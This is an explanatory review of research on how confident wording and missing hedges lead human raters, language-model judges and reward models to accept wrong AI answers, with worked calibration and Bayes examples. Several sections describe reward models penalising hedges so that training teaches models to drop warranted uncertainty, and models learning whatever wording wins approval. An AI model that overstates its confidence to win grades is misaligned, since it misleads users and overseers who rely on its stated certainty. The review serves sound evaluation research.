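# How confident wording and missing hedges lead graders to accept wrong AI answers

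## Expressed certainty and the task of grading an answer

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use grades of their models' answers to tell whether a new model is better than the last one. Much of the training also uses these grades directly. People do some of the grading and other models do the rest. Often neither can fully check an answer, because the question is obscure, checking would take hours, or nobody has written down the right answer. These graders can still tell how confident an answer sounds, and researchers have run experiments to test whether that changes the grade.

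Take the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?", which Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, use to introduce their work on how models express confidence. The capital is Nouakchott. Nouadhibou is the country's second city, and so a plausible mistake. A model might reply in any of these ways:

- "It's Nouakchott." (plain and right)
- "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." (hedged and right)
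- "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou." (hedged and wrong)
- "It's Nouadhibou." (plain and wrong)

A grader should presumably rank the right answers above the wrong ones. It is harder to say whether "I'm not sure, maybe" should lower or raise an answer's rank, and whether that should depend on the city that follows.

### Markers, hedges and plain answers

The vocabulary comes from linguistics. An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure the speaker is without changing the claim. A hedge, which Zhou and colleagues and several other groups call a "weakener", is a marker of doubt, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure, but". A strengthener is a marker of certainty, such as "I'm confident that". A plain answer has no marker.

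Zhou and colleagues put 284 exam questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, mostly with prompts that encouraged the models to express their certainty, and collected 76 different strengtheners and 105 different hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reuses the 20 most common of each. "I am confident" and "I am certain" make up about a third of its strengtheners. Its most common hedge is "I'm not sure", followed by "I cannot say for certain" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". An answer with a strengthener can still be wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' example "I'm confident the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam".

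Papers define hedging differently, which matters when comparing their figures. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into "hedged", "qualified" and "assertive". The "qualified" group includes plain statements as well as answers with "likely" or "generally", which many readers would call hedges. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a wider definition of hedging that includes opposing arguments and caveats. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the "hedging rate" is the share of questions a model did not attempt. That differs from hedging an answer, because "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" still names a city that a grader can mark right or wrong, while "I don't know" gives the grader nothing to mark.

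### Wording, percentages and probabilities

To find out how sure a model is, a tester can also ask it for a number. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence in it, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Another measure is the model's internal probability. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so some answers are more probable than others, whatever confidence the finished text expresses. Outsiders often cannot read those probabilities, so Wei and colleagues estimated them indirectly by asking each question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared.

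A model's wording may not match its internal confidence. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 answered a question about how to bring on a sneeze. Repeated samples agreed with each other and with the answer key, which suggests high internal confidence, yet the answer included "not completely confident" and "I think". Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Earlier work had recommended raising it to bring internal probabilities closer to accuracy, but the models still produced more strengtheners than hedges.

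Confidence stated as a number is easier to study, since a researcher can calculate the gap between a stated confidence of 80% and an actual accuracy of 60%. Hedge words have no numeric value, so *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports only how accuracy is ordered across levels of hedging, with no calibration error. But graders mostly see words. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for conversational hedges by default and percentages only on request.

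Researchers assess expressed certainty, whatever form it takes, on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely expressed certainty matches the actual share of correct answers. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. Discrimination is how well expressed certainty separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more expressed certainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

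A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If it is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, so the percentages don't help anyone decide which answers to check. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), Apple's on-device model did badly on both measures. Its stated confidence averaged about 99%, with an AUROC of 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on arithmetic word problems. Spontaneous wording was little better, with an AUROC of 0.56 in the five models that Sadi and colleagues studied.

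### Who grades, and how

A human rater reads an answer and gives a verdict. A language-model judge is a model prompted to do the same. A reward model works without instructions. Developers train it on preference data, which records which of two responses someone liked better, until it can give any response a numerical score. They then use the scores to train another model.

Graders may score one answer by itself (pointwise grading) or choose between two (pairwise grading). *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tests judges both ways. In the pointwise test, the judge sees a question, one output and a reference answer (a known correct answer), and must reply yes or no. In the pairwise test, it sees an instruction and two outputs, one right and one wrong, but no reference answer, and the prompt forbids a tie.

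Wording probably has much more room to influence a grade when the judge has no reference answer. With a reference, grading is close to checking whether two answers match. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that their reference-guided judge had graded, and disagreed with it on two. Without a reference, the judge has to recall the correct answer or work it out. If it can do neither and isn't allowed to declare a tie, it has to choose on some basis other than correctness.

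A judge can make two kinds of error. Marking "It's Nouadhibou" right is a false acceptance, and marking "maybe it's Nouakchott" wrong is a false rejection. Judges can make these errors even when they have a reference answer. In a quality check on SimpleQA, a person answered 1,000 of the questions afresh and the judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues found that 15 of those 56 were false rejections. Counting the two kinds of error separately matters because a bias can reduce one while increasing the other. A judge that rejected every hedged answer would reject many correct ones, but it would also reject every hedged mistake, so its overall accuracy might look respectable.

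### From preferences to training

A bias in a reward model does not stop at the grade. Training begins with raters who read two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then adjust the reward model until its scores predict those picks. In the usual formulation, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses,

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so a gap of two points means that the rater should pick A about 88% of the time. Nothing in the procedure checks whether either response is true. If raters pick unhedged responses a little too often, the reward model can learn to mark down the hedge itself. In the next stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The whole process goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.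 If "I'm not sure" reliably costs points, the language model learns to leave it out, including in cases where it had good reason to be unsure. Developers also use reward models to filter data and to choose the best of several candidate answers, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, point out, and the same penalty would carry over to those uses.

### What a good grader would do with a hedge

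Fein and colleagues say what they think the scores should look like. Write C for a plain right answer, I for a plain wrong one, and +U for the same answer with an expression of uncertainty in front ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think…"). Then the ideal is

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

This is the order of the Mauritania list. The middle inequality is about correctness, and the outer two are about wording. A hedge should never raise the grade of a right answer or lower the grade of a wrong one. This makes sense because a reader may waste a few minutes checking a hedged right answer, but may not check a plain wrong answer at all.

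OpenAI's Model Spec has nearly the same ranking, with "no answer" placed between the hedged right answer and the hedged wrong one. Its example is MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may well have memorized it. Giving that hash plainly is fine, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor flaw. A model is unlikely to have memorized the hash of "gremlin", so the Spec recommends admitting doubt and suggesting a proper tool. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe it's" breaks the guideline, and giving it without a hedge is worse. The Spec adds that none of this is a reason for a model to stop expressing uncertainty.

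Fein and colleagues apply the ranking to a reward model *with capability on the task*. This condition is necessary because which wording deserves the higher score depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer is worth 1 point if plain and 0.8 if hedged, that a wrong answer is worth 0 if plain and 0.2 if hedged, and that the grader thinks the city is right with probability p. The plain version then has an expected score of p, and the hedged version 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. The plain version scores higher only if p is above one half. A grader who suspects the answer is wrong should therefore prefer the hedge, and a grader with no idea should be indifferent. The ranking doesn't justify preferring plain answers whatever their content, but Fein and colleagues found roughly that preference in the five reward models they tested.

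A grader who checks only correctness would ignore how confidently an answer is worded. A marker of confidence or doubt, by definition, does not change the claim, so it cannot change whether the claim is true. SimpleQA applies this principle. Its judge accepts an answer that fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, and rejects one that contradicts it, "even if the contradiction is hedged". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* uses the same standard, under which adding markers should not change a good judge's accuracy at all.

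| Answer | Ideal ranking (Fein and colleagues) | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Nouakchott." | Highest | Accept |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | No higher than the plain right answer | Accept |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou." | No higher than either right answer | Reject |
| "It's Nouadhibou." | Lowest | Reject |

The right standard depends on what the grade is for. A benchmark of factual knowledge should count the facts a model gets right. If "I think" lowered the count, two models with the same knowledge could get different scores because of their wording. A grade for the overall quality of a reply should also consider wording, since it is part of what the user receives. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake would have serious consequences.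 Grading on correctness alone gives a model no reason to do that. It even rewards guessing, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* notes of plain accuracy scores, because a guess, unlike "I don't know", might be right.

Even a correctness grader cannot ignore wording completely, because heavy hedging can amount to not answering. The SimpleQA-style judge in *Cortex* (2026) has a separate grade for replies too vague to make a factual claim, so someone has to decide how vague is too vague. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran the original SimpleQA judge ten times on each answer to find the ones it graded inconsistently. Hedges and soft refusals were among the recurring problem cases. One question asked how many years a television character had worked in his department, and the reply said that he had been there a very long time but that the show gave no exact number.

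The two standards conflict less than they seem to. The ranking from Fein and colleagues uses "at least as high as", so a grader can satisfy it by giving both right answers one score and both wrong answers a lower one. The standards differ on whether a grader may give a small bonus to a plain right answer or a hedged wrong one, which is reasonable when judging quality but an error when judging correctness. Neither standard lets a grader score a wrong answer higher for being plain, or score a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one.

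### Two claims about wrong answers

The common claim that confident answers mislead graders could mean that confident wording raises a wrong answer's grade, so that "I'm 100% certain it's Nouadhibou" gets a higher grade than "It's Nouadhibou." It could also mean that leaving out a hedge raises the grade, so that "It's Nouadhibou" gets a higher grade than "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou." Comparing only the certain and unsure versions cannot separate these effects, so an experiment also needs the plain answer as a baseline.

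Confident wording and missing hedges can affect grading differently. Most of the judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* favored plain answers over answers with added expressions of certainty, and favored both over hedged answers. With such a judge, leaving out a hedge helps a wrong answer, but adding "I am certain" hurts it. A developer who removed only the expressions of certainty would not change the plain wrong answers, which have the larger advantage.

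## How well a model's wording tracks whether it is right

In measurements of real models, hedging gives some indication that an answer is wrong, but it is usually closer to random than to a reliable sign of error. A grader who cannot check an answer therefore usually has only a weak reason to prefer one stated without hedges.

### Markers on request: nine models from 2023

Zhou and colleagues made an early measurement between June and November 2023, using four-option exam questions on 57 subjects. They asked the questions in 49 ways and collected about 125,000 replies. With a bare exam prompt, only 5% of answers had any epistemic marker. The share rose to 16% when they asked the model to reason step by step, and to 65% when they asked it to show its certainty. So they had asked for nearly all the markers they could study.

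Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Hedges were therefore a useful warning, but strengtheners gave little assurance, since almost half of the answers that had one were wrong. Models also used strengtheners more often than hedges (20% of answers against 14%), and 17% of all wrong answers had a strengthener. Six of the nine models used strengtheners more often, while two of the smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used hedges more often. Zhou and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to training on human preferences.

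These models are now very old, and a marker written on request may not mean the same thing as a spontaneous one. Users and graders reading ordinary output see only the hedges that a model adds without being asked.

### Spontaneous hedges: five models from 2026

In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues tested whether models hedge when they have to guess. They told five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to answer "accurately and concisely". The instructions didn't mention confidence. They asked each of 142 factual questions in two forms, with the same answer key for both. One form was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" The other left out whom or what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that answers the short form has to guess which chief the user means, so if models hedge their guesses at all, they should do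 it here.

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the short questions. Among the answers they attempted, the error rate was 52.0%, up from 39.1% on the complete questions, but their wording hardly changed. They hedged in 27.3% of their wrong answers to short questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They named the person or thing they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers to short questions.

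Across both forms, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. That 75.3% consists of the 2.1% of wrong answers that used emphatic words like "definitely" and the 73.2% in the "qualified" group of plain statements and weak hedges. The typical unhedged mistake in these models is therefore a plain statement with no claim to certainty.

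The two raters at first agreed only moderately on how hedged an answer was, and had to reread their definitions and score the wording again. They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so Sadi and colleagues moved 247 clarification requests and refusals to a separate category before the final analysis. Without that correction, a reply like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" would have counted as a hedged error, and hedging would probably have seemed a better sign of error than it is.

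### What a hedge is worth, and what its absence is worth

Hedges appeared on 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones. A grader needs the reverse figure, the chance that an answer is wrong given how the model worded it. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. It is simplest in odds, the chance of error divided by the chance of being right:

odds of error after seeing the wording = odds of error before × (share of wrong answers with that wording ÷ share of right answers with that wording)

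The five models got about 44.3% of their attempted answers wrong, so the odds before seeing any wording are 0.443 ÷ 0.557, or 0.795. For a hedged answer the calculation is

0.795 × (24.7 ÷ 11.1) = 1.77, which is a 64% chance of error.

For an answer with no hedge it is

0.795 × (75.3 ÷ 88.9) = 0.67, which is a 40% chance of error.

These match the error rates that Sadi and colleagues counted directly, 64.0% and 40.2%. The same figures for 1,000 typical answers look like this:

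| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 109 | 62 | 64% |
| No hedge | 334 | 495 | 40% |
| All answers | 443 | 557 | 44% |

Hedged answers are about 20 points more likely than average to be wrong, while unhedged answers are only 4 points less likely. The second difference is small because about 83% of the answers have no hedge, which keeps their error rate close to the overall rate. A grader who accepted every unhedged answer from these models would accept 334 of the 443 wrong answers.

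The AUROC of 0.56 comes from the same numbers. If each answer is classed as either hedged or not, the AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the hedging rates for wrong and right answers, here 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) ÷ 2, or about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues used three levels of wording, which lowers the figure slightly. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, neither has a hedge about two times in three, and a grader going by hedges then has to guess which is right.

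The percentages depend heavily on the starting error rate, and 44% is high. Half the prompts had a crucial word missing, and 14 of the 142 questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. Suppose a model hedged the same shares of its right and wrong answers but got only 10% of all its answers wrong. Its hedged answers would be wrong 20% of the time, which is double the overall rate but still leaves most of them right. Its unhedged answers would be wrong just under 9% of the time.

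The arithmetic also assumes that the model decided where to hedge. In many experiments on graders, a researcher instead adds "I'm not sure, but" to a fixed answer. That hedge carries no information about whether the answer is right, so a grader should not adjust for it. A grader used to ordinary text might adjust anyway, so some of what looks like pure prejudice in these experiments could be a habit that is mildly useful elsewhere. That habit could justify only a mild penalty for hedging, and only when the grader has no better evidence about the answer.

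### A null result and a strong one

In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) found that hedging words such as "maybe" and "possibly" did not separate models' right answers from their wrong ones. Radau removed the options from 1,365 multiple-choice questions on MRI physics and the operation of GE's MRI scanners, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B answer in their own words. Another model marked the answers against the key. The four models scored between 37% and 61% overall and between 14% and 30% on scanner operation, compared with 93% to 97% overall when they could see the options. Over the 5,460 answers in total, hedging predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model.

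That figure could mean that the models hedged right and wrong answers equally often, or that they hardly hedged at all, which would also put the AUROC near 0.5. Radau gives no count of hedges that would settle it. He had also told the models which scanner to assume, because some had been declining to answer for lack of context, and this removed nearly all such replies. Either way, the absence of a hedge doesn't help a grader judge whether an answer is right. But if hedges were merely rare, the few that appeared might still have been good warnings.

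*Don't Pick a Winner* has the most encouraging figures, from a system built to produce meaningful hedges. The system answers questions from retrieved facts that may be wrong, and it first has the language model write short notes of what it already knows. It does this six times over, on the theory that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it guesses. A small, separately trained network then estimates the chance that each note is true, and turns the estimate into words. A note scoring 0.8 or more gets "I am confident", one between 0.5 and 0.8 gets "I believe", and anything lower gets "I am not sure, but possibly". The language model reads the notes with these phrases attached and writes an answer, including a statement of what it knows "as far as I know". The accuracy of that statement followed its wording closely:

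| Wording of the statement | Qwen3.5-35B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% right | 70.9% right |
| No marker | 58.7% right | 61.1% right |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% right | 51.2% right |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% right | 30.0% right |

Even the strengtheners are informative here, since answers with "I am confident" were right more often than plain ones. But the information comes from the trained network, whose estimates separated true notes from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. When the language model judged its own notes one at a time, the AUROC was 0.60 to 0.65. In a further test, the system stated every note with "I am confident", and its overall score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell by 7.1 points with Qwen and 9.3 with Llama. Hedges can therefore carry a good deal of information if a developer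 builds it in, but those the models in the other two studies produced by themselves were less informative. Even in this system, Qwen left two-thirds of its statements unmarked.

### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

To use a hedge well, a grader has to know how often that model is right when it uses the hedge. This may differ from what the hedge suggests in ordinary English. If a model said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% likely to be right, a grader could learn to read "perhaps" as 90%. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether models use markers, meaning words that express confidence or doubt, this consistently. They asked seven models for answers containing markers on seven datasets, which covered subjects including general knowledge, arithmetic, medicine and law. For each marker, they computed the share of answers containing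 it that were right, and used this share as the marker's numerical value on new questions.

The values assigned to the markers worked fairly well within a dataset, with an average calibration error of 8.2 percentage points, but the error rose to 17.7 points when the same values were applied to another dataset. The simpler method of asking the models for a percentage gave an error of 16.6 points, slightly lower than the marker values gave on unfamiliar data.

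Some of this drift comes from differences in question difficulty. Bayes' rule implies that if a model keeps its hedging habits and the questions get harder, the accuracy of answers with each marker will fall. Liu and colleagues found that a marker's accuracy rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset (an average correlation of 0.76). But a change in difficulty alone would leave the markers in the same order of accuracy, with "fairly certain" still above "I think". When Liu and colleagues compared the order across datasets, the average rank correlation was only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It stayed at 0.21 when they kept only markers that a model had used at least 100 times, so small samples are not the main explanation. The models' hedging habits also seem to change from one subject to another. More accurate models were more consistent,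 though with only seven models that is a rough trend at best.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied a similar question in 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They compared markers with the model's internal confidence instead of its accuracy. They estimated that confidence by sampling more replies to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the original sentence. A marker's average confidence on one dataset again predicted new cases from that dataset better than cases from another. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average error was 0.11 within the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose less, from 0.08 to 0.12.

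The order of the markers looked much more stable than in the earlier work, with correlations of 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as a marker. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not change for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Much of the apparent stability therefore came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. A grader can learn much more from whether an answer is hedged than from whether it says "probably" or "I believe". No wording guarantees a right answer, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample.

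*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* uses decades of psychological research to assemble a table of how people read 115 confidence markers, with an average of 336 human ratings per marker. "Toss-up" has a value of 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. When applied to the markers used by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, these human values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school arithmetic problems, where they did worse than chance.

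The researchers then calculated which values best fit the models' record of right and wrong answers, and these often differed from the human values. For example, the models tended to use "possible" when they were surer than a person using the word would be. So a human grader who takes markers at face value will usually be right about the general direction but can misread particular phrases.

### How often current models guess

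Most answers come without a hedge, and how far to trust these answers depends a great deal on how readily the model guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, measures this directly. It takes the questions a model did not get right and reports the share that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The company, which tests and compares AI models, calls this share the "hallucination rate". The rate does not take into account how the model worded its answers.

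In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to questions they didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but guessed much more freely. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, which implies that it got about 22% of all the questions wrong, for a rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Together with its 11% rate, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong.

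Models have improved quickly on this test. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported when the test launched that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones, for a net score just above zero. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

On a rough comparison, a grader would learn far more about whether an answer is wrong from the model's name than from the absence of "I think". Excluding partial answers, Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24% of the questions it chose to answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon on about 7%. If both models hedged in the proportions that Sadi and colleagues measured, a missing hedge would lower the chance of error from 24% to 21% for Claude and from 7% to 6% for Gemini. That assumption is generous, given how much hedging habits vary. Human readers, however, tend to rely on a plain, unhedged answer almost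 as readily as on one that claims certainty.

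## Why human raters miss errors in assertive answers

People often judge a claim by how sure the speaker sounds. This can work well with other people, but a language model's wording is a much weaker guide to whether it is right. Raters who judge AI answers this way will tend to accept errors that are stated confidently. Two experiments on AI output have found signs of this, although one changed much more than tone and the other found a fairly small effect.

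### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists call this habit the confidence heuristic. Thomas and McFadyen proposed it in 1995 as a piece of game theory. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), Pulford, Colman and colleagues explain it with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pasta restaurant. Ava's sister has told her the Thai place is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either, so Ava will probably argue for the Thai place with some confidence. Even if she never mentions her sister, Ben does well to assume she knows something and accept her choice.

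The theory assumes that speakers sound as sure as their information warrants, and that listeners find confident speakers more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that if both assumptions hold and the two people want the same outcome, the heuristic reliably leads them to the best joint decision. The heuristic should matter most when reasons are hard to put into words, because then only a speaker's manner shows how good their evidence is.

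Pulford and colleagues asked pairs of students to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the other could not see. On most trials, one likeness was good and the other resembled nobody. The students could talk before choosing, and their pay depended on both choices. In a pilot where people worked alone, those with a good likeness picked the right face 73% of the time, and those with a poor one 7%. People with a good likeness were also more confident. They averaged 71 out of 100 when right and 44 when wrong, while people with a poor likeness averaged 38 when wrong. If the student with the better likeness were always the surer one, a pair that followed the surer student would be right 73% of the time. A pair that chose whom to follow by coin toss would be right about 40% of the time.

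The experiment confirmed the heuristic, and a second one with geometric shapes found a much larger effect. A third found similar effects in face-to-face conversation and instant messaging, so people can convey confidence through words alone. This matters for AI answers, which are mostly text. The better-informed partner also tended to suggest an answer first, which may itself have been persuasive. A rater usually reads the AI's answer before forming their own, which gives the AI the same advantage.

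A rater may respond to confidence as Ben does, but a language model's wording doesn't follow its knowledge as closely as Ava's does. With the five models that Sadi and colleagues studied, someone who chose between a right and a wrong answer by picking the more confidently worded one would be right only about 56% of the time.

### When confidence stops persuading

Confidence persuades less when the speaker has something to gain. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says that a car is good for at least five more years. The dealer probably knows more than the customer, but the customer has good reason to ignore the confident tone. An AI answer may deserve some of the same suspicion, because training on raters' approval can teach a model to use whatever wording scores well. Raters may not be suspicious, since the model doesn't appear to be selling anything.

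In research reviewed by Pulford and colleagues, people who knew the answer to a problem with a demonstrable solution could sometimes convince others without sounding sure. But another experiment on problems with right answers tested five possible influences on whether people took advice, and only confidence predicted it. The effect of confidence was also strongest among people with little expertise. These findings suggest that a hedge should lower an answer's rating only a little when the rater can follow the proof or already knows the fact, and more when the rater can judge only by tone. Consistent with this, human judges who had reference answers showed no bias against hedges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*.

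Feedback can also make confidence less persuasive. Price and Stone (2004) found that people making hypothetical stock market choices preferred overconfident financial advisers. Later work found that advisers could lose some of this appeal once feedback exposed their overconfidence. Similarly, Tenney and colleagues found that people gave a confident witness the benefit of the doubt at first, but stopped when the witness turned out to be confident about something false.

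The confidence heuristic predicts that a rater will accept a confident mistake on first reading. The witness studies suggest that people can unlearn this, but only by finding out that the confidence was misplaced. A rater who grades two hundred answers without learning which were wrong therefore has no reason to become warier. If the answers come from several unnamed models, even a rater who catches a mistake doesn't know which model to distrust.

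### Cautious and assertive system prompts

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for the effect in the kind of ratings that developers use. They had five models (two sizes of Cohere's Command, MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B Chat) summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the tone with system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives along with the user's request. The raters did not see these prompts. In one prompt, the researchers told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it did not know the topic. In another, they told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. In two more, they requested simple or complex language, and a baseline group had no such instruction. The models produced 1,500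 outputs in total.

Three separate groups of crowd workers rated these outputs. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another marked each output for seven kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and how complex it was. Using separate groups was sensible because one judgment can influence another. When the error checkers also scored quality, their scores were more closely related to the errors than those of people who had not been looking for errors.

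Hosking and colleagues then annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table compares their rates with the crowd's for factual errors and inconsistencies. An output is inconsistent if it misreports something in the request, such as when a summary changes what the article said. The table excludes refusals.

| System prompt | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: authors |
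|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd raters found fewer errors than the authors did in every type of output, and the gap was much wider for assertive outputs. The authors found factual errors a little under twice as often as the crowd raters in cautious outputs, almost five times as often in baseline outputs, and eleven times as often in assertive ones. Inconsistencies followed the same pattern, even though raters could find them by comparing the output with the request on the same screen.

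The raters probably did little checking. They had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of over £13 an hour. That implies less than three minutes to read a request and two responses and check both for seven kinds of error. Tone should influence raters most when they do so little checking. In an earlier round of the study, raters also agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind.

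Outputs rated as more assertive also got higher quality scores. The correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which way the influence runs, since good responses may simply seem more assertive. The wording of the question makes that explanation more likely. Raters had to judge how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and people who find a response persuasive will usually also think it is good.

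The assertive system prompt raised quality scores only slightly above the baseline, while the cautious prompt produced the lowest scores. This suggests that sounding unsure lowered scores more than sounding sure raised them, although the cautious prompt did much more than add hedges.

Even the factual errors that raters noticed had little effect on quality scores. In the earlier round, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors in 900 outputs and another group score their quality, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. Since the estimate relies on errors that raters found, it doesn't show how people would have scored an output if they had known about the errors they missed.

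The paper also contains some evidence that RLHF may make answers more assertive. At the same quality score, outputs from Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models' outputs. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe this evidence as preliminary and uncontrolled, because the models also differed in base model and training data.

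### What else the system prompts changed

Hosking and colleagues conclude that raters trust assertive responses more and are less likely to spot the errors in them. Their experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of tone, because the system prompts that changed the tone also changed the claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B replied under the cautious prompt that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. Under the assertive prompt, it gave a recipe with different quantities from the baseline recipe and added water and a boiling step.

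The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and so made fewer factual claims that could be wrong, which is how Hosking and colleagues explain their lower error rate. The cautious prompt also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Excluding refusals from the error comparison was reasonable, and including them does not change the conclusions much. But excluding them leaves the cautious group with only the requests the model still answered, which may have been easier than the rest.

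The gap between the crowd's and the authors' error rates can widen even if tone has no effect on the crowd, because the outputs themselves may contain more errors. If the crowd workers had ignored tone and marked factual errors in 4% of every group, the gap would still have widened by 12 points, since the authors' rate rose from 12.5% for cautious outputs to 24.6% for assertive ones. The actual gap widened by about 17 points. More than two-thirds of the widening therefore comes from the authors finding more errors, and less than a third from the crowd finding fewer.

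The authors' rates also depend on very few outputs. Their percentages fit groups of about 48 cautious, 59 baseline and 57 assertive outputs, of which 6, 12 and 14 would contain factual errors. Differences this small could easily be chance. The crowd's figures must come from a larger set, since one of them is 0.2%, which is impossible in a group of 59. Because the two sets of outputs differ, comparing their averages can't show how often the crowd missed an error that the authors found.

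The authors were not neutral experts either. They had written the hypothesis and the system prompts, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Hiding which prompt produced each output would not have helped much, because the tone would usually have revealed it. If they read the assertive outputs a little more suspiciously, that alone would have widened the gap.

The best evidence in the study is that the rate at which crowd raters marked factual errors fell from 7.1% to 2.2% as the outputs became more assertive. The content can't easily explain this drop, because the authors found more factual errors in the assertive outputs. Not every change of style had this effect. When the language changed from simple to complex, the crowd's rate was about the same (5.1% and 4.4%), although the authors' rate fell from 25.0% to 18.6%.

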